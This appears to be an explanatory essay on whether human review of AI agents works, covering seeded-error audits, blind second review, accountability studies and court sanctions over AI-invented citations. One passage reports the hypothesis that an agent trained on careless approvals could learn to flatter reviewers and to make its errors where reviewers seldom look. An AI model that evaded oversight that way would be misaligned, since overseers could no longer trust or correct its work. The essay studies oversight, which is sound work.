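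This may be a sensible use of limited attention. A programmer who watches a whole task can notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal, which is hard to tell from a single command. However, an interruption doesn't show that the user stopped the agent in time or for a good reason. People who became experienced users may also have differed from the others at the start.

A person who monitors a reliable agent for rare mistakes is doing much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers, and is likely to miss more as time goes on. Anthropic concluded from its study that effective oversight will need new infrastructure for monitoring agents after release and new ways for people and AI to manage risk together. Software would probably have to do most of the monitoring and alert a person when something looked unusual.

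Interruption is also useless once the harm is done. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through an hour of editing and restore the old files, but a deletion may take less than a second. The insurer has more time to intervene. It could hold every reduced payment for a day before sending the letter and run a second check overnight. In the morning, a handler could review the few claims where the two checks disagreed and withdraw decisions if necessary. The householder would wait one day longer.

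## Whether carelessness can be detected from what reviewers do

An organisation can act on careless review only if it can distinguish it from careful review. People trying to detect carelessness look for reviewers who approve too much, work too fast or show too little curiosity. The approval rate is the easiest of these signs to collect, but on its own it is one of the worst indicators of carelessness.

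### The approval rate

Suppose three reviewers each handle 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. D rejects 80% of the wrong proposals and 1% of the correct ones. E rejects 10% of the wrong proposals and 0.1% of the correct ones. F reads nothing and rejects 179 proposals at random, because a manager has complained about reviewers who never reject anything.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98.2% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
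| Wrong proposals approved | 20 | 90 | 98 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 99 | 10 | 177 |
| Rejections that were justified | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| All decisions that were right | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |

E lets through four and a half times as many errors as D, yet their approval rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points. F's approval rate is the same as D's. Two more refined measures, the share of rejections that were justified and the share of all decisions that were right, are even more misleading because E scores higher than D on both.

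The catch rate immediately distinguishes the three, but to calculate it the manager must know which 100 proposals were wrong, and an insurer that knew this wouldn't need reviewers. The manager therefore has to rely either on signs that tend to accompany careful review or on errors the insurer already knows about.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who check a programming agent's work, distinguishes three kinds of oversight that an organisation might measure. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful reviewers think they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to find evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. An insurer's ordinary logs record only behavioural oversight.

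### What the logs show

Very short review times can reveal carelessness, because a handler cannot read a two-page plumber's report in three seconds. Longer times are much less informative. A distracted handler can be slow, and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment the people with the ledger decided faster than those with the full log without doing any worse.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers with their own earlier work. Two warning signs would be review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and times that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. A handler who spends 22 seconds on both a one-page claim and a twelve-page one is probably not reading the second. This comparison is fairer to quick readers than a fixed minimum time, but it is not much harder to cheat, because a handler who knows about it can leave a long file open without reading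 it.

The override rate, the share of proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes, carries the same information as the approval rate. It is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is true over a long enough period. At 84 claims a day, D would by chance reject nothing on about one day in five, but in only about one five-day week in 2,000. E would reject nothing in more than two weeks out of five. A manager should therefore worry about a month without a rejection, but not about a single day.

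A reviewer can escape this test by rejecting a few cases, as F's record shows. If a handler disagrees with the agent less each month, the handler may be giving in or the agent may be improving, and only a separate measurement of the agent can show which. A high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the reviewing is good either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about corrections in general and recommends that organisations read individual cases alongside the figures.

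Requests for more evidence come closer to the definition of careful review, since a reviewer can't be swayed by a document they never saw. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake. A handler who opens the plumber's report on a £40,000 claim as rarely as on a £400 one has probably stopped weighing the consequences of a mistake. But this measure misses people who look at contrary evidence and then discount it, and a handler can fake it with one click by opening a document without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* tracked participants' eyes, which shows more than any log could, but handlers would have good reason to object to wearing the equipment all day.

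Written reasons can reveal a misunderstanding that a click would not. An auditor who reads "Slow leak, see corroded joint" can see where the handler went wrong. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that people who make high-stakes decisions justify them in their own words. But many reasons are too vague to be wrong. An insurer could test for this by asking colleagues which of five claims a given reason belongs to. If they do no better than chance, the reasons contain nothing specific to the case. Reasons written by a language model would easily pass this test, so written reasons were probably better evidence of thought when writing them took effort.

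### A second opinion

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the first reviewer's decision or, ideally, the machine's proposal. Blinding matters because seeing a suggested answer can sway the reviewer. The AI company TinyFish describes a study of more than 7,000 labels in which people who saw a model's suggestions moved their own answers towards them. Agreement rose from about 40% to as much as 87%, and they became more confident in their answers.

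Blind review makes it possible to estimate the catch rate without a full list of errors. If second reviewers find 60 wrong proposals in a large sample, and the first reviewers had stopped 30 of those, the first reviewers' catch rate is about 50%. This assumes that the 60 were no easier to catch than the errors the second reviewers missed. If both groups overlook the same hard cases, the true rate is lower.

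Agreement between the two reviewers is very weak evidence of care when they approve nearly everything. Two people who each approve 99.8% of claims will agree at least 99.6% of the time, however carefully they read. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme case of two automated graders that pass everything. They agree perfectly, and the standard statistic for agreement beyond chance is undefined.

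The larger obstacle is the time second reviews take. If one claim in a hundred is wrong and second reviewers catch 80% of errors, they must rework about 7,500 claims to find 60 wrong ones, which takes 625 hours at five minutes each. Results from smaller samples vary widely. In Jarmak's example, an ordinary sample of 100 items contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

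Waiting for complaints costs less but works less well, because complaints reveal only errors that somebody notices and minds. An underpaid householder may not know that the policy covered the full £4,000, and an overpaid one has no reason to complain. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not know how to object, or may fear the consequences, so a small number of complaints does not show that decisions were good.

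### Guns that are not in the bag

With seeded errors, the organisation knows where the errors are because it put them there. Reviewing sixty seeded claims takes five hours, whereas second reviewers need 625 hours to find sixty real errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking how many seeded errors reviewers catch in normal work over time, and periodically measuring how many they catch unaided. If a handler finds 90% of the seeded errors alone but 50% with the agent's proposal on the screen, the handler knows the work but is relying on the proposal.

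Airports have the most developed system for testing reviewers with planted cases. Real bombs and guns hardly ever pass through a checkpoint, so a screener could do the job badly for years without anyone finding out. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, adjusting the weapon's colour and brightness to suit whatever lies above or below it. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat. The system then records the answer and gives the screener feedback, which screeners otherwise almost never get.

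At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate (the share of projected threats they detect) falls below a minimum must take further training and pass a test on X-ray images before they return to the checkpoint.

All this depends on the projected weapons looking like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, first interviewed nine screeners about what reveals an image as fake. Five said the software sometimes put weapons in impossible places or at odd angles, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe or a bomb floating at 45 degrees in a neatly packed bag. Four mentioned placements that were physically possible but that no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

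The researchers then had 51 professional screeners at one European airport rate 600 projected images. At least twelve people rated each image.

| Rated as showing | All images | Weapon in a bag | Weapon among loose items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misplaced or misaligned weapon | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| An unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| At least one of these | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projected threats, in line with the 80 to 90% found in earlier studies. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this figure probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. By a rough calculation, if screeners had spotted every unrealistic image, they would still have found about 82% of the realistic ones, so the miss rate would rise from 12% to 18%. But an image that looks realistic to a screener may still be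 easier to spot than a weapon hidden by someone trying to evade X-ray screening. Screeners rarely see real explosives, so they can't be sure what a realistic image of one looks like, and they can't report clues that they respond to without noticing.

The scores seem more trustworthy for comparing people. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who detect more projected threats also do better in a certification test. That is reassuring, but the certification test doesn't involve real threats either. The direct way to find out whether the skill carries over would be to send inspectors through the same checkpoints with hidden dummy weapons and compare each screener's two scores. The rating study did not do this.

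It also didn't test whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats, which Riz à Porta and colleagues call its most important purpose. Projection might help because it makes targets more common and gives feedback. But mixing in more common targets was not enough for Wolfe's volunteers, who improved only after concentrated bursts with feedback. If projection does keep screeners alert, anyone who uses it only occasionally will measure a hit rate that may not hold after the planted weapons stop.

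The researchers' remedies would also suit an insurance office. They recommend inserting more weapon images into scans of real bags, especially cluttered ones, where a false position is hard to detect. They would still put some among loose items, so that screeners don't learn to ignore the trays. Another approach is to build and inspect complete images in advance, but this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag and notice that it doesn't match.

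An insurer could make realistic errors more easily, since its claims are already documents. It could take old claims whose correct settlement is known, change the names and dates, and restore the agent's original mistake. It would have to ensure that approving a seeded claim didn't trigger a real payment. Handlers might still recognise a seeded claim from an out-of-sequence policy number, or warn one another. They could also raise their scores by rejecting everything doubtful, so the insurer should also count how often they reject correct claims.

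### What sixty catches prove

Suppose a handler catches all 60 seeded errors. If the handler's true miss rate is m, and each seed is an independent test, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − m)⁶⁰

A handler who misses 5% of such errors has a 4.6% chance of catching all sixty. So if the handler catches all sixty, either their miss rate is below about 5% or something has happened that would happen less than one time in twenty. This gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 5% with 95% confidence. For n seeded errors and no misses, the bound is approximately 3/n. One miss in the sixty raises the bound to about 8%.

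*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many audits an organisation needs for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. It needs 17 if a quarter of the audited items would fail, 90 if 5% would, and 459 if 1% would. A few audits can therefore expose gross carelessness, but detecting occasional carelessness can take hundreds. Anthropic gave each of its testers a single dangerous command, which was enough to estimate the group's catch rate but provided very little information about any individual tester.

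A manager who tests many people also has to allow for luck. If 50 handlers each miss 5% of errors, two or three of them will probably catch all 60 seeded errors by chance, even though they are no better than the rest.

The most important restriction is that the bound covers only errors like the ones in the test. Suppose 70% of the agent's real mistakes are sums that don't match the invoice, and handlers miss 2% of these. The other 30% are misread causes, like the corroded joint, and handlers miss 60% of these. Overall, they miss about 19% of real errors. If the insurer seeds only wrong sums because they are the easiest to create, most of its handlers will catch every error in long runs of seeds, and the insurer may in good faith report a miss rate below 5% to its regulator.

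To fix this, the insurer needs seeds drawn from real errors that people missed, including those found through appeals and blind second reviews, rather than more seeds of the same kind. It should then weight the results by how common each kind of error is. It will still have no seeds for mistakes that nobody has discovered.

### Surveillance, and measures that become targets

Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend many of these measures, warn that they amount to workplace surveillance. An employer who collects review times to find out when people need a break can later use them to decide whom to dismiss. This could be unfair to someone who reads more slowly because of a disability, or who has a bad month because of a sick child, since both would show up in the figures as a problem. The data also becomes less reliable, because reviewers who expect it to be used against them will try to make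 their figures look good.

That leads to the second objection, which is that a measure loses much of its value once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). If the insurer disciplines handlers who spend less than a minute on a claim, many reviews will soon last just over a minute. A manager who looks only at the average review time will report an improvement, even if handlers are no more careful. In a monograph, Jarmak warns that scores can keep rising after the quality they stand for has peaked, and advises engineers to watch the relationship between the two. The insurer could do this by checking whether handlers who take longer still catch more seeded errors; if they don't, review time is no longer a sign of care.

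Seeded errors are less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than measures that a handler can satisfy without examining the claim. If the seeds are realistic, the handler can score well only by doing the job, which is to find wrong payments without rejecting many right ones. Their weakness is that they may not be realistic. In Bassetti's ethnographic study of airport security, cited by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners recognised some projected threats because they looked artificial. A screener may therefore do very well on the test by searching for signs of projection, which real threats don't have.

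Seeding is less intrusive if the office pools the results and discards the handlers' names. If 50 handlers each receive two seeded claims a week, the office collects 100 results weekly and would learn within a week or two whether its review step works. A single handler would take 30 weeks to reach 60 seeds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed seeds should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

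Anonymous results don't show who misses errors, so they can't do everything that advocates of exposure want. A team miss rate of 10% could mean that all 50 people miss a tenth of the errors, or that 45 miss none and five miss all of them. These cases need different remedies, and the insurer can't find the five without keeping names. It could start with anonymous figures and collect individual ones only if the team's results were poor, which would at least give handlers a reason for the collection that they could examine.

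### When careless approvals train the next model

Undetected careless approvals do further harm if developers train the next agent on them. Of the 100 wrong proposals, reviewer D approved 20 and reviewer E approved 90. A developer who trains the agent on E's decisions therefore rewards it for 90% of those mistakes.

The developer may not notice, because more than 99% of E's approvals are of correct proposals. Reviewers' mistakes aren't random, so the many correct examples are less likely to outweigh them in training. If handlers regularly accept the reading of "corroded joint" as a slow leak, nearly every example of that error in the training data will be marked as approved. Training will remove the blatant errors, which handlers do catch, and the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people find convincing.

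Mitchell and colleagues fear that the problem could go beyond particular errors. If tired reviewers approve any summary that is short, fluent and confident, training may favour such summaries, which make further careless approval more likely. An agent might even come to make its mistakes mainly where reviewers seldom look. They present this loop as a possibility and support it with research on related behaviour, such as models that learn to flatter their users. The size of the effect in deployed agents is still unknown.

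There is better evidence that careless approvals distort measurement. In the labelling study that TinyFish describes, researchers also tested models against labels that people had made with a model's help, treating those labels as correct. The models' scores rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the models had not changed. The insurer would make the same mistake if it estimated the agent's error rate from its handlers' rejections. E's 20 rejections would suggest an error rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 1%. E's override rate would then equal the estimated error rate, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that E was careful.

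Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should use approvals for training only if they also check them against an independent measure of review quality. Errors that the insurer deliberately plants in proposals provide such a measure. If handlers miss half of the planted errors of a certain kind, their approvals of similar proposals deserve little weight. The developer must also remove the planted errors from the training data, because each one that handlers missed would teach the agent the same mistake.

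### How often anyone checks

TinyFish cites a survey of 86 deployed AI agent systems and says that 74% relied on human verification, but that none had been evaluated by comparing outcomes with and without the review step.

The survey is real, but the last part of the claim isn't among its findings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and identifies 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents with deployed systems answered the one about methods of checking quality. The 74% refers to 23 of those 31. In that question, "human-in-the-loop" included expert review, crowdsourced ratings and people deliberately trying to make the system fail. The last two don't require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect.

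Pan and colleagues report that 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as older software or people doing the work. That comparison tests whether the agent is worth having, not whether the reviewer is. The paper reports no figure for comparisons with and without review, so it doesn't show whether any of the 86 teams made one.

The researchers' 20 interviews included two teams that had a language model score its confidence in each output, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and also sent a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample lets them measure what the filter misses. One of these teams, which automates insurance approvals for medical care, learns of some mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval.

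Other reviews suggest that measurement is uncommon but give no figure. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared metrics for accountability in the 122 studies they examined. Technical researchers measured the models' errors, while governance researchers measured neither oversight nor redress. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a literature divided between conceptual papers and controlled experiments on mostly artificial tasks, with little research on how people oversee these systems at work.

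The neglect matters because review doesn't reliably help. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which both TinyFish and *READY or Not* (2026) cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. A combination that does worse than the person alone can still beat the AI alone, so review may still help, but an organisation can't assume that it does. *READY or Not*, which proposes a way of deciding whether an agent is fit for use, requires the organisation either to measure the success rate of human review or to state openly what rate it assumes.

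Part of that measurement takes little work. Without review, all the agent's proposals would have gone through, so the results with and without it differ only where a reviewer stopped something. An insurer that keeps the original proposals can have experts rework just those cases. For D, they would rework 179 of 10,000 claims and find that review removed 80 errors and caused 99 needless delays. For E, they would rework 20 claims and find ten errors removed. This doesn't measure the errors that got through, which is what the seeds are for. The people who built the agent may also have tested it less thoroughly because they knew a handler would look, and the claim files don't record that effect.

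## Whether being held to account makes reviewers more careful

Seeded errors can show an insurer which handlers miss wrong payments, but the insurer's knowing this doesn't make them read more carefully. People who want to expose careless review expect accountability to make handlers more careful. A handler who may have to explain an approval, and may face consequences for a bad one, has a reason to open the plumber's report. The handler also has a reason to prepare a good excuse, and psychologists have found both reactions.

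### Who asks, and when

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Accountability helps most when people learn before deciding that they will have to justify themselves, when they don't know what their audience thinks, and when the audience will judge how they decided instead of how things turned out. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that, for accountability to help, people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

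An earlier experiment helps explain these conditions. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) distinguished three ways people cope with having to justify themselves. If they know the audience's view, they can adopt it with little effort. If they don't know it, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, so they think in a more complex way. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments that support what they did.

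Most insurers would fail to meet these conditions without noticing. The handler usually answers to a supervisor who wants claims closed and whose department chose the AI agent, so the handler can guess that the supervisor would like them to agree with it. If the supervisor asks for reasons only after the householder complains, the handler will defend the £1,150 figure. If the handler knows that someone from another office, whose opinions they can't guess, will ask about a few of this week's decisions, they have more reason to consider whether the joint failed overnight.

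### Experiments with automated aids

The early experiments were about how people judge other people, and their findings might not have applied to computer advice. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with automated advice. Students they held accountable for overall performance or for accuracy showed less automation bias, missing fewer events that the computer hadn't flagged and following fewer of its wrong instructions.

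*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. An insurer would want this result, since accountability made up for the less reliable aid. But each of the four combinations of aid and accountability had only about 13 students.

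Results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same link among students and commercial pilots, and those who felt accountable also made fewer errors. But nobody assigned this feeling at random, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

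The null result may be because pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. A review of AI experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), offers some support for this explanation. It found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake. The four that didn't report bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. If motivation explains most of the difference, laboratory studies exaggerate both how careless professionals are and how much an employer would gain by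 holding them to account.

In most of this research, an authority figure was in the room. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) removed that influence. Forty people played a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the resources they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it's unclear whether the promised interview made anyone feel more accountable. An insurer needs the effects of accountability to last for years, but Wilkins points out that most of these experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

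### Judging the reasoning or the result

Under process accountability, handlers answer for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, for whether it was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on managing employees, reviews experiments that favour process accountability, though it also describes blind spots in that research. Judging claims handlers on single results would often punish care and reward carelessness, because careful handlers are sometimes wrong and careless ones are usually right.

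A later experiment with forecasters complicates this advice. In a ten-month tournament, researchers randomly assigned people to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for their reasoning, or for both. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters dealt with many questions and could learn how each had turned out, so they had a chance to find out what worked, which claims handlers seldom get.

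Judging sixty answers together would make luck matter less. The insurer might therefore judge handlers by their results over a long series of claims with seeded errors, but by their reasoning when it examines a single real claim.

Rewarding good results doesn't remove the AI's influence. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra work. Accountability has to motivate reviewers to do that work on every claim, even when they check hundreds in a day.

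### The decision that is easiest to defend

Accountable people sometimes choose what they can best defend over what they think is best, a habit called defensive decision-making. Hall (2015) lists harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including flawed performance evaluations, wasted resources and more age stereotyping. A handler who thinks the leak was probably sudden but can't prove it may feel that following the system's recommendation is easier to defend.

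Observers don't necessarily accept that answer. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 people judged others who had followed or defied advice. They held a decision-maker less responsible for following a human adviser than for following an AI, but they punished both about equally. The AI was therefore, if anything, a slightly weaker excuse than a human adviser. Reviewers may still use that excuse. When *Would I Regret Being Different?* (2025) asked people how they would justify having relied on an AI or an expert, a common answer was that they had overestimated the adviser's abilities.

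Accountability can also push people away from good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to worry about how they looked to others used an AI's recommendations less and got fewer answers right, even though they were paid for correct answers. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes how an employer could create the same worry. The study recorded each worker's choice before showing the AI's, so workers knew someone could count how often they changed their minds. The AI was right 85% of the time, so refusing its help in order to look independent was usually a mistake.

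Both distortions come from guessing what the audience wants. A handler will approve too much if the supervisor dislikes delays and reject too much if the supervisor admires independence. In signal detection terms, accountability may move the criterion in either direction without improving d′, the handler's ability to tell which cases should be approved.

Asking for reasons can backfire if the request comes after the decision, because a handler who has already clicked "approve" has a commitment to defend. The insurer would do better to ask what evidence points each way before the handler chooses. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. Brandes explains that they let the agency elaborate on those grounds later but not supply new ones.

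People can also make the record look better without reviewing more carefully. Falsification is the extreme case, but practitioners in the survey that Brandes cites also described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records or put events in favourable categories. A manager at the insurer could classify an underpayment as "new evidence received" instead of "reviewer error", and every field would still be complete. Harsher consequences for errors give people more reason to do this. Zhao and colleagues, whom Brandes also cites, show that a record written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing. That is a good reason to have someone outside the claims department classify the errors.

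### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

American court filings provide a test outside the laboratory, with stronger accountability than most reviewers face. A lawyer signs each filing and is responsible for its citations, the other side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and judges impose penalties in public. Checking that a case exists is also much easier than deciding whether a joint leaked slowly.

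In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, recalls that he expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and calls that expectation naive.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), it lists 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. People without a lawyer account for many of these, and they often have neither a lawyer's training nor access to legal databases. The entries that involve lawyers are therefore the better test. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted them for the United States on 12 October 2026:

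| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, including awards of legal fees. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have raised penalties because lighter ones did not deter people. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. That month, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, 2026) reported that a judge had removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute after finding that both had used AI to argue it.

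Some lawyers kept citing false cases even after a judge had warned them personally. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain himself. His explanation contained another false citation, and he then filed a proposed reply brief that cited another invented case. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

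National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another case, in which a court imposed a financial penalty on a company and its lawyer in September 2025. The company's filings in 2026 again contained invented cases, and so did its brief opposing further sanctions. The lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of the motions. He had earlier let other people file papers through his account, so a signature didn't show that he had seen them.

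Lawyers have also tried to cover up their mistakes. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who found the problem before a hearing, didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. In an Oregon case, somebody deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the legal claims that rested on them, which the court called a cover-up. Some judges have responded by treating honesty as a reason for leniency. One appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge penalised two lawyers but not a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

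An insurer could copy this by treating an error that a handler reports more leniently than one that an auditor finds.

### Why the count can't settle the question

It is tempting to conclude from the rising count that sanctions don't work, but the count depends on several things besides how carefully lawyers check. It equals the number of filings, multiplied by the share written with AI, the share of those drafts that contain an invented citation, the share of these that the lawyer fails to catch, and the share of the remainder that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are meant to change mainly the fourth. The figures below are invented, except that the shares of filings written with AI follow a real estimate:

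| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Written with AI | 1,000 (1%) | 18,000 (18%) |
| Drafts with an invented citation (30%) | 300 | 5,400 |
| Caught by the lawyer | 150 (50%) | 4,860 (90%) |
| Reach the court | 150 | 540 |
| Appear in a court decision | 30 (20%) | 216 (40%) |

In this example, the number of public cases rises sevenfold while lawyers become far better at catching invented citations.

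The estimate comes from *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. Software flagged AI-written text in about 1% of them in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. If those flags were accurate, AI use rose 18-fold while the database entries involving US lawyers rose 90-fold, so the problem became five times as common per AI-written filing. But if half the complaints flagged in 2023 were false alarms, and false alarms stayed equally common, AI use rose about 35-fold and the increase per filing was less than threefold. Opponents and judges have also learnt to look for invented cases, which could explain the remaining increase. Complaints are also a poor guide to AI use in briefs, which cite far more cases.

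Lawyers also could not have relied on better tools to solve the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not become steadily rarer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites research that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal tools.

Even a reliable rate would not show what lawyers would have done without sanctions. Every lawyer in the country has been able to read about *Mata*, so there is no comparison group that never faced the threat. The database includes lawyers who ignored the threat but not those who started checking because of it. Comparing harsh judges with lenient ones doesn't help much either, because judges give the heaviest penalties for the worst conduct.

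The threat of a penalty may also deter less than its size suggests. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee needs five minutes to check each of 60 citations, and values an hour at $300. The check costs $1,500. If a $3,000 penalty were the only concern, the lawyer would save money on average by skipping the check unless the chance of a penalty was above one in two. Most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations. But Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) warns that uneven penalties may encourage some people to gamble, and rare penalties create the same incentive.

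The court cases show that holding professionals to account through a signature, a public record and a real penalty doesn't guarantee that they will perform even a simple check. We can't tell from these cases whether accountability makes lawyers check more often than they otherwise would.

### A trial that could

Courts could measure the missing rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. *Commit or Abstain?* describes proposed rules that would require lawyers in California to verify their citations and signers in Texas to vouch that theirs are not fabricated. A state could introduce such a rule to its courts in random order, audit filings throughout, and compare courts that had the rule with those that did not yet have it.

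An insurer could run a better trial because it can plant errors in claims. It would randomly assign whole offices to one of three arrangements, so that colleagues under different rules didn't sit together. In the first group, the software would record decisions as usual. Handlers in the second would know in advance that someone from outside the office, whose views they don't know, would ask how they reached a few randomly chosen decisions. Handlers in the third would answer for their results on the claims with planted errors. In the second and third groups, poor work would need to have real consequences, such as retraining or the loss of a bonus.

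The effect of giving written reasons should be tested separately from the effect of being held to account, because writing may improve thinking even if nobody reads the result. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) provides a model. It randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each of eight AI writing suggestions and justify every choice, and another 65 to make the same choices without giving reasons. Because some suggestions were sound and others flawed, researchers can distinguish better judgement from a general tendency to reject suggestions.

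The insurer should also vary the workload within each group, giving some offices 84 claims per handler a day and others 400, because reviewers who are held to account may still be less careful when they have less time. Naito cites research which found that when a promotion reduced the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The promotion hadn't made the examiners any less answerable for their decisions.

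The insurer would need about 390 seeded errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. Fifty handlers per group, each receiving two a week, would supply that many in a month. The figure of 390 assumes that answers are independent, but answers from the same handler or office tend to be similar, so the insurer would actually need several times as many. The trial should also run for at least a year and compare the last months with the first, in case the handlers get used to the questions.

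If the handlers who expected questions had a higher d′ than the others at the end of the year, accountability would have improved their judgement. If they caught more errors but also rejected more correct claims, with d′ unchanged, it would only have made them more cautious. If accountability helped at 84 claims a day but not at 400, the insurer would have to cut the workload before it could expect accountability to help.

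## Who bears the consequences of careless review, in practice and in law

The handler's name is on the record of the £1,150 payment, but a manager set the pace of 63 seconds per claim. If the householder complains, the handler, the manager or the insurer could bear the consequences.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had only limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the machine in a similar way, because people go on trusting the technology and treat the nearest human as the faulty part.

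One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly after watching for a long time, but the certificate covers only the machine, so a failed handover can only be the pilot's fault. An insurer would create the same problem if it counted its claims agent as working whenever the agent paused for approval, because every wrong payment would then be the handler's error.

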